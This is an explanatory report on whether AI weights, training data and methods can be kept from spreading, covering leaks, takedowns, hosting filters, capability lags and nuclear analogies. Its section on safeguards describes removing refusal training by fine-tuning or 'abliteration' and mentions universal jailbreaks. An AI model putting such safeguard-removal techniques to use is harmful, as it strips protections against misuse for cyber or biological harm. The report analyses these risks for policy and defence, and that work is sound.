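# Can AI Algorithms, Training Data and Model Weights Be Kept from Spreading, and What Security Would It Take?

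## What an AI system is made of and which parts can be copied

AI non-proliferation is the effort to prevent or slow the spread of an AI capability to more people, companies or states. The term "non-proliferation" comes from nuclear policy, where governments have tried since the 1960s to limit how many states have nuclear weapons. In AI, the effort covers the finished model, the methods behind it, the data it learned from, and the chips it runs on. Chips are physical objects, but the rest are files and ideas that anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost, and most of the difficulty is in controlling these.

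Those who favour restriction worry chiefly about misuse and about rivals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Many such safeguards depend on the company running the model itself, and they are much less effective once someone else has the model file. A rival who obtains a model or a method saves the money and years spent developing the original. Sharing also benefits research and gives access to countries that cannot afford to build such systems, so restriction has drawbacks even where it works.

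### Three inputs and one product

Computer scientists have long divided machine learning into computing power, data and algorithms. Ben Buchanan called these the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He summarized how they fit together: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

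Computing power, or compute, means specialised chips and the electricity and buildings they need. Data means the text, code, images or measurements from which a model learns. "Algorithms" is the loosest term and in practice covers most of what the builders know about turning chips and data into a good model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training itself, such as the architecture of the network or a way of cleaning data. Others are applied afterwards, such as the method of refining a model with human ratings of its answers, or a technique that makes the finished model cheaper to run.

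A language model starts as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, set more or less at random, and a program that uses them to predict the next word in a piece of text. During training, software compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across billions or trillions of words. When training stops, the weights hold what the model has learned, and the developer saves them as a file.

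Buchanan's example was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI trained in 2020. The engineers assembled almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, and trained a model with about 175 billion weights. After that, anyone who wanted to use GPT-3 needed the weights, a comparatively short program to combine them, and enough chips, but no longer needed the training text, the training cluster or the engineers.

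Stolen weights and a stolen method are therefore useful in different ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that whoever has the weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research of their own. A method is not a working model, but it can improve every model its new owner later builds, if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

### Counting chips, copying files

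Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if the holder can keep other people from using it. Enriched uranium is both. A kilogram in one reactor cannot fuel another at the same time, inspectors can weigh it, and making more takes a plant that is hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) draws the analogy with AI chips. A chip running one party's computation cannot run another's at the same time, and whoever has physical possession of it can unplug it. A hacker who hijacks a cluster loses it when the owner notices. Large clusters are also conspicuous, because 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes.

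Files and ideas behave differently. A copy leaves the original where it was, so the owner may not notice that anything has happened. The second copy costs as little as the first, and deleting the original does nothing to the others. Sastry and colleagues use an existing name for this, the "copy problem", and they see the same split in nuclear history, where information proved much harder to withhold than physical goods. They rate the inputs and the finished model on four properties that matter to a regulator:

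| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

These are judgements rather than measurements. As the column for the trained model indicates, a finished model is hard to detect and quantify, but very few organisations can produce one at the frontier. Control is therefore comparatively easy before the first copy leaves its maker.

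The case for controlling chips also has weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues concede that a state could put a data centre underground, and that finding one does not reveal what its chips are computing. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) adds that chip controls assume dangerous capabilities need large, visible clusters, an assumption that small models and downloadable weights undermine. Chip controls are part of the wider dispute over non-proliferation, but chips matter here mainly as a contrast to the parts that can be copied.

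### How long a copy takes

The Paris company Mistral reports that its model Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the file is 1.05 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop. At eight bits per byte, that is 8.4 trillion bits, which a line carrying 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer in about 2.3 hours. At two bytes per parameter, another common format, the file size and transfer time double. Real connections seldom reach their rated speed, but links inside and between data centres are often far faster than a gigabit per second.

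Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors in its own data centres, which amounts to nearly six million processor-hours. Copying the model takes about one six-hundredth of those two months and requires no training.

A file's size offers some protection when the connection is slow. At 1 megabit per second, the same file would take 97 days to transfer, so an owner who caps outgoing traffic gains time to notice a theft. Smaller artefacts are less protected. GPT-3's 540 gigabytes of filtered text would take 72 minutes to transfer over the gigabit line, and a new training method may fit on a page of notes or be memorised.

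Anyone who copies a model's weights still needs hardware to run them. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, every example in the model's documentation uses eight graphics processors. The model is a "mixture of experts" with 128 specialised sub-networks. At each step it uses only four of them, along with one that is always on, so about 52 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces the arithmetic but saves little memory, because the full set of weights normally has to stay in memory. At one byte per weight, that takes about 130 gigabytes on each of the eight processors. This is too much for a home computer, but a university department or a criminal group with money to rent machines could still run the model. An operator serving thousands of users of a model in high demand needs thousands of chips, according to Sastry and colleagues.

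### Published, leaked, served, secret

How much control remains over a file, dataset or method depends on which of four conditions it is in. The condition applies to each artefact separately rather than to the AI system as a whole, so a company can publish a model's weights and keep its training data and training method private.

From 6 October 2026, customers could use Mistral Large 4 through Mistral's interface, while the weights stayed on the company's own machines. Mistral could then cut off a customer, tighten a safeguard or take the whole model down. On 29 October, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Since then, Mistral has had only a licence to control how others use them. The licence allows further training and commercial use, but requires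 a separate agreement from anyone who wants to sell the model as a service to others. Such terms constrain firms that have lawyers and something to lose, but they cannot recall weights that have been downloaded.

The owner of a *published* artefact has given it to everyone and keeps only legal and moral influence over it. The artefact's capability can also improve after release. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and many of these are inexpensive. A small team can take weights it could never have produced and make them better at a particular task, including a harmful one.

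An artefact has *leaked* when somebody outside holds it without the owner's consent. If that person posts it on a public site, others can copy it just as they could if the owner had published it, though the owner can demand its removal and sue those who use it openly. Sastry and colleagues regard such remedies (intellectual property, contracts and criminal law) as far from perfectly effective, especially across borders, and worry that restrictions on information will burden people who obey the law without stopping law-breakers and foreign actors. A leak can also stay private. An intelligence service that has stolen a model has good reason to keep it secret, in which case only one more party holds the model and the owner may never find out.

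Many leading commercial models are *secret but served*, meaning that customers send questions and receive answers while the weights stay with the company. This gives the company real control, because it can check who its customers are, log what they ask, refuse some requests and switch the service off. But thieves may try to steal the weights, and the answers themselves reveal information. A competitor can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may also partly infer a model's architecture from its published test results, its outputs and the time it takes to respond. They cite the concept of reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, as an idea that others could easily notice and reverse-engineer.

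An artefact is *wholly secret* if nobody outside the organisation can query the model or read about the method. The owner then has only its own people and machines to worry about, but either can still leak it. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Secrecy also does not stop someone else from inventing the same thing independently, and outsiders cannot test a model they do not know exists.

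Models mostly move between these conditions in one direction. A company can make a served model secret again by withdrawing it, except for the answers already given out, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have downloaded.

### Denial, delay and cost

People who argue about whether non-proliferation can work often have different aims in mind. The most ambitious is **permanent denial**, which means that some actors never get the capability. Guarding a particular file forever is at least conceivable, but guarding what it can do is much harder, because others can build their own and the compute they need keeps falling. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 13 months. Over five years, that would cut the requirement about 140-fold, with a range of roughly 25-fold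 to 2,500-fold. The trend may flatten, but even a 25-fold cut would bring many more actors within reach of a capability that only a few could build at the start. To deny it permanently, a government would have to keep restricting methods and chips as well as the file.

**Delay** is a more modest aim and can be measured in months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term shelf life for the period in which an insight remains valuable to its owner, before better techniques replace it or somebody else discovers it. This can be weeks or years, and a secret that would last only a few weeks is hardly worth expensive protection. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, estimates that open-weight systems catch up with the frontier in three months on average, and concludes that defenders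 have only a brief window. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on which systems and tests one compares. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Three months are worth having if hospitals and utilities repair their software in that time, but achieve very little if nobody repairs anything. According to the notes to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, American leadership in compute "buys the U.S. time, not safety", and the advantage disappears unless the country also builds energy and enforcement capacity and adopts the technology well inside government.

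The remaining aim is to **make a capability harder to obtain and use**, so that fewer actors can acquire it, even if some still do. Security at AI companies works this way, and RAND's scales apply the same idea by matching levels of protection to classes of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. Thieves also face obstacles after a theft. They need processors to run stolen weights, and a great many processors, along with data and engineers, to use a stolen training recipe, though a thief who lacks these can sell the recipe to someone who has them. A defence that only a major intelligence service can break may be completely successful against a criminal gang, but it has failed if the aim was to keep the model from that service.

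## What happens once model weights are online

A developer that releases a model's weights normally uploads them to its own page on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. At first this is the only public copy, and the developer or the site can withdraw the weights by deleting it, but only until someone else has downloaded them.

### Mirrors and torrents

People who have the files often upload them again, to another account or another site. To remove such a copy, or mirror, the developer has to find it and persuade its host to delete it, and the host may be in a country where the request has no legal force. A large site can help by computing a fingerprint of the original file and refusing any upload whose fingerprint matches. This catches only exact copies, because changing even one weight out of a trillion produces a different fingerprint.

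BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, doesn't need a host. The software cuts a file into small pieces, and everyone who downloads the file also sends pieces to others. The link people share only helps their software find other participants and check that each piece is genuine, and it contains no part of the model. A website can delete the link and an internet provider can disconnect a subscriber, but people can still download the model as long as the remaining participants hold every piece between them.

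### The LLaMA leak

All of this happened to Meta in March 2023 with its language model LLaMA. The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a comparison in which it outperformed the larger GPT-3 on all 20 tasks. On 24 February Meta offered the model to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported at the time that Meta approved them case by case. But those it approved received the weights themselves, so each held a complete copy and could pass it on.

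One week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies soon appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link there.

Meta responded with takedown requests. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted a message from GitHub's staff about one of them, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The best-documented request is a 20 March notice to GitHub from Meta (2023) against repositories that hosted the model or helped people download it. GitHub users can copy a repository with one click, and the site records which repository each copy came from. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed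 as much as the original.

The takedown was effective within GitHub, but it came 17 days after the leak. GitHub could reach the 403 repositories only because it had a record of which were copied from which. Nobody has such a record for copies on torrents or private disks. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June, written as part of a US Senate subcommittee's work on AI, Hawley (2023) still complained of the model's "unrestrained availability".

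A much faster withdrawal also failed. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The conditions for a recall seem nearly ideal, since Microsoft had owned the only public copy, noticed its mistake the same day, and could delete the files without anyone's permission.

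### Smaller copies and altered copies

The files also change as they spread. Users compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. LLaMA's largest version takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 33 at four bits, and the smallest version shrinks to 3.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The compressed model is somewhat less accurate. It also has a different fingerprint, so a site that blocks only exact copies of the original will let it through.

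Other users fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. Some upload the complete new weights, while others upload only a small file of changes that anyone with the original can apply. A developer that wants to suppress these derivatives has to recognise that they are based on its model, and they keep working even if the page they came from is taken down. Only the hosting site's operator can see many of them in one place, and it can delist them there.

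Fine-tuning can add a lot to a model's abilities. The Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at coding and autonomous work solely by fine-tuning the earlier GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that part of that training was practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-equipped team could have tried the same without asking Z.ai.

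### Why the safeguards stay behind

A company that offers a model as a commercial service may use separate software, called a classifier, to screen questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the customer. The weights don't include this software or the company's checks on its customers, so someone who runs the model on their own machines starts without them.

Measurements suggest that closed models depend heavily on safeguards run by the company serving them. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of legitimate and harmful uses of AI in cybersecurity, separates refusals by the model from interventions by the provider. For the closed models, 5,586 of 5,614 refusals (99.5 percent) came from the provider's content filters or from a switch to another model, and the other 28 came from the models themselves. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that most refusals in biology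 also came from the provider's filters.

These figures do not show that the models would have complied in all the other cases. A filter that stops a request at once acts before the model can refuse, and 863 of 865 refusals with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *CyberDualEval* were immediate. The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 are more informative because it processed about 247,000 tokens (word fragments) on average before the provider's filter stopped it, so it had typically got far into the task without declining. A thief who took only the weights of such a model would not be constrained by the filter, which had been the main barrier to misuse.

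One safeguard is part of the weights themselves, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can therefore remove it by training the model further on examples in which it complies. Another method, "abliteration", finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Such changes take little expertise or money, and thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced models are on Hugging Face, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*.

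People often don't need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards before misusing it. In 2026 SaferAI, a nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2 with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays the results from a TechCrunch report, puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the two in capability. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The capability comparison is therefore weaker for cyber, because Claude's ability there was not fully measured.

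Government testers found slightly more resistance. CAISI, the US Department of Commerce's AI testing centre, described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused tasks, mainly reverse-engineering software, but complied after testers repeated the request a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* When CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it helped with exploit development without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

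The Next Web's article also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can repair those models on their own servers, and every customer gets the repaired version. Z.ai can do this for customers of its own service, but it cannot repair the copies of GLM-5.2 that other people run themselves.

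### Can training make safeguards stick?

Removing a model's safeguards does more harm when they were holding back more dangerous capabilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, measured this by comparing models with their safeguards in place to the same models after modification. It tested open Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, for dangerous knowledge and skill in biology, chemistry and cyber. The gap between the two versions widened with model size, because small models have little dangerous knowledge for refusals to hold back. The same simple edit can make a large model much more dangerous.

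Dombrowski and colleagues see this as a reason to develop tamper-resistant safeguards. Usually, the developer simulates an attack during training by repeatedly fine-tuning the model towards the harmful skill, then adjusting the original weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. If this works, an attacker needs more data and computing time to restore the skill. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data.

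The developer has to choose its defences before release, based on the attacks it can imagine and has the resources to simulate. An attacker who has the file can then try one method after another in private, and needs to succeed only once before sharing the result. A test in which a safeguard withstands a thousand steps of fine-tuning therefore shows only how much effort one kind of attack requires, and someone may later find an attack that requires less. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees the safety of open weights, although combining several could reduce the risk meaningfully. It seems prudent to plan on the assumption that a determined group can undo the safeguards in any model it can download.

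### How far open models trail closed ones

If a capability will lose its safeguards once it is in open weights, defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates this lag using a score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how far back it had to go to find a time when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

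The method is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of statistical re-estimates. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 at its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4.

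In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer such networks and they lack active defenders. Its internal tests of models from most of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so by this measure the gap had narrowed. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months on cyber and six on overall capability.

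More recent evidence points to a somewhat longer lag. AISI had warned that its July figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps in cyber skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. When AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, The Decoder reports. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index, according to its *Open-weight models* page. Z.ai's own figures, which Axios reported in August, had put GLM-5.3 ahead of both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a public benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities.

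Such contrasts are one reason to suspect that public benchmarks make open models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, and Epoch acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap would then become nearly eight months. Private tests may in turn overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, some of which may serve a degraded version. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that the standard tests give every model the same simple tools instead of the coding software that developers train their models to use, so the results may not reflect real work. The comparison may also omit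 the best closed models, because companies sometimes withhold them.

On this evidence, four to eight months is a reasonable range for the average lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones, with the higher end more likely for difficult cyber work. The average does not establish when any particular danger becomes public, and a model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

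Reaching a given level of performance also takes less and less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Most of these are newer, better small models, not compressed copies of the old large ones, so protecting the old models' weights would not have prevented this.

### What remains controllable

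Controls are strongest before the weights are released. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because of the model's cyber capabilities, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Software makers can use such a delay to find and fix flaws before everyone has a model that can find them.

After a model's weights are released, control shifts to the businesses that serve it to many people. A company that sells access to an open model has customers, a bank account and an address, and it can install the same kinds of filter as a closed developer. All ten refusals that *CyberDualEval* recorded for Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro came from the host's content filter. Hosts can also use ready-made filters, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Governments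 could require hosts to use filters. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models for cyber risk does not cover open models so far.

Licences constrain the same visible firms. They protect the developer's income better than they protect the public, because the people governments worry about most do not sell products under their own names.

The hardware a model needs also limits who can run it, and larger models need more. Mistral Large 4 fits on eight processors. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz, would fill about 22 of the same kind at one byte per weight. Compressing the weights to four bits each would halve that number. Cloud companies can ask who is renting their processors, but they generally cannot see what a customer's model is doing.

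Restricting chips limits the number of attacks more than it limits who can attack. AISI calculated that one long attempt to attack its simulated networks would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A government that restricts chips can make it expensive to run a hundred thousand such attempts at once, but at these prices it can do little to prevent a single attempt.

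## What a published algorithm gives to those who read it

A published method, unlike a file of weights, is useful only to readers who can build a model with it. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a better rule for dividing a training budget between model size and amount of text, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained with it. Developers had been training very large models on comparatively little text. The researchers found that a smaller model trained on more text does better with the same amount of compute. Rethink Priorities' 2022 collection of case studies, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, estimates that the rule cuts the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 to roughly a third. The rule is simple enough that every reader could learn it from the paper, but most still could not afford a third of a multi-million-dollar training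 bill.

A paper usually describes the network's design and training procedure and reports test results. A code release adds a program that carries out the procedure, often with the exact settings. Readers who want to train the model still need chips, engineers who can keep thousands of processors working together, and often the training data. Chips are the most expensive of these. Rethink Priorities estimates, with wide margins of error, that the compute for an average project of GPT-3's kind, including failed attempts, cost about 16 times as much as the salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text.

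### Tacit knowledge

Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for skill that people cannot fully write down. Riding a bicycle is a common example. Most riders cannot explain how they do it, and nobody learns it from a list of instructions. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is whatever people can put into "words or symbols" and so store and copy, according to a definition by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

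MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge more than most people realize. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew, no matter which documents survived.

Part of the evidence comes from Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Many physicists expected that producing plutonium and enriched uranium would be hard and that building the bomb itself would be easy. The laboratory's first plan called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because it had decided to purify plutonium on site, but many were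 solving engineering problems that the physicists had thought were simple practical matters.

The Soviet Union began copying the American atomic bomb with more information than any reader of a scientific paper gets. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their article. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though its attempt to copy the bomb included scientists who had worked on the original.

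These times reflect more than tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union had to produce its plutonium in a country the war had devastated. MacKenzie also concedes that later programmes can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is and borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude weapon.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. It wanted to learn how far a newcomer could get with public knowledge alone. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, reports that the physicists could communicate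 with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through a facial expression.

After three person-years of work, they had a design. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, later told Dobson that it would have exploded with a force of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's.

But nobody built the device. The exercise assumed a country with explosives plants, workshops and plutonium, and a typical estimate for the reactor and processing plants was $60 million. The design may also have been less sound than Frank suggested. Two critics at the laboratory, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote that the laboratory's detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' results, but the Nuclear Museum notes that heavy redaction makes it hard to tell how serious the disagreement was. Frank also doubted that just any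 three physicists could have succeeded, since these were in the top quartile of American PhDs.

The experiment and the argument about tacit knowledge are compatible. Able people who know that a bomb is possible can probably work out a design from public sources. MacKenzie and Spinardi were mostly concerned with the harder job of turning a design into a working weapon. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a state also needs money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project to do this.

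### From weapons to software

A software design is much easier to turn into a working product than a bomb design, which leaves out the machinist's skill. A training program will do the same thing on another laboratory's computers if that laboratory has the same data and similar chips. Researchers who release their code therefore pass on many small choices that they would never have thought to put in a paper. Mistakes also set a project back less, because an engineer can quickly test a new method on a small model.

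This advantage shrinks as training runs grow. Some failures appear only at large scale, where each attempt is expensive and few people have practice diagnosing them. Rethink Priorities estimates that a team building a GPT-3-like model needed at least two years of collective experience with models of that scale, including how to debug them. Money could replace some of the skill. On a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a developer could afford to fail more often, and about four people with two years of experience between them would have been enough. These are rough estimates for an old model, and frontier training runs are now much larger. Still, four people is far fewer than the 3,000 at Los Alamos, so tacit knowledge is probably a weaker barrier in AI than in weapons.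 Chips are a closer parallel to plutonium, because both are physical inputs that even a perfect design cannot replace.

In AI, as in weapons design, it also helps to know that something can be done. The Livermore physicists counted this knowledge among their advantages over wartime Los Alamos, where nobody had been sure that a bomb would work. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google's own AI teams already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, and had mainly lacked the insight that it would be so useful. It also found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up its imitators more than sponsored computing or free software did. A company reveals what is possible whenever it demonstrates a product, even if it publishes nothing about how the product works.

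### How long replication has taken

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but it took 23 months for an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 to succeed, when Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. Another attempt, by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, had not succeeded by the time of Rethink Priorities' study. Most of the necessary insights were public, so secrecy explains little of the delay. Rethink Priorities attributes it to the cost of compute and the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. Meta's final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI's, partly because it used newer chips that were up to six times more efficient.

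Reasoning models spread faster, although OpenAI kept its method secret. It previewed the first of them, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek may have started before o1 appeared, so the work may have taken longer than the four months between releases. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that R1 and its predecessor V3 rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute and budget. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. DeepSeek could act quickly on a new idea because it already had chips and an experienced team.

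The leading developers have stayed about this close since. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The ten best models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among others, were within about 0.2 points of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 points a year. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about the same amount. These gaps are in test scores, and a follower can close them without rediscovering the leader's method, by using more chips, using a different technique or training on answers from the leader's model.

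### What a lead is worth

Researchers often measure better methods by how much compute they save. If the compute needed for a given result halves every *h* months, a developer who is *t* months behind needs 2^(t/h) times as much compute as the leader.

The best-known estimate of the halving time *h* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It is about eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14, and is based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. At eight months, a year's lead is worth about 2.8 times the compute and a four-month lead about 1.4 times. A rival four months behind could catch up by using 40 percent more chips or training for 40 percent longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate,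 a company gains an extra 40 percent in under three months and a factor of 2.8 in about eight, but a developer that cannot buy more chips cannot catch up this way.

Other estimates vary widely. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found slower progress in image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms cut the cost of running language models by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of two to six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues reached estimates that were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

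The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, which is close to what a latecomer would want to know. But the result depends on how much weight its author gave each level, which was a matter of judgement.

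| Assumed progress | Value of a year's lead | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute halves every 14 months | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Compute halves every 8 months | 2.8× | 1.4× |
| Compute halves every 5 months | 5.3× | 1.7× |
| Sixfold gain a year | 6× | 1.8× |
| Sixtyfold gain a year | 60× | 3.9× |

If algorithms improve sixfold a year or less, a four-month lead is worth less than a doubling of compute. This probably overstates the value of secrecy, because it assumes that followers learn nothing in the meantime. In practice they read each other's papers and make their own discoveries. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a year's lead is worth about 2.8 times the compute. If half of that year's halvings became public as they happened, the lead would be worth about 1.7 times the compute.

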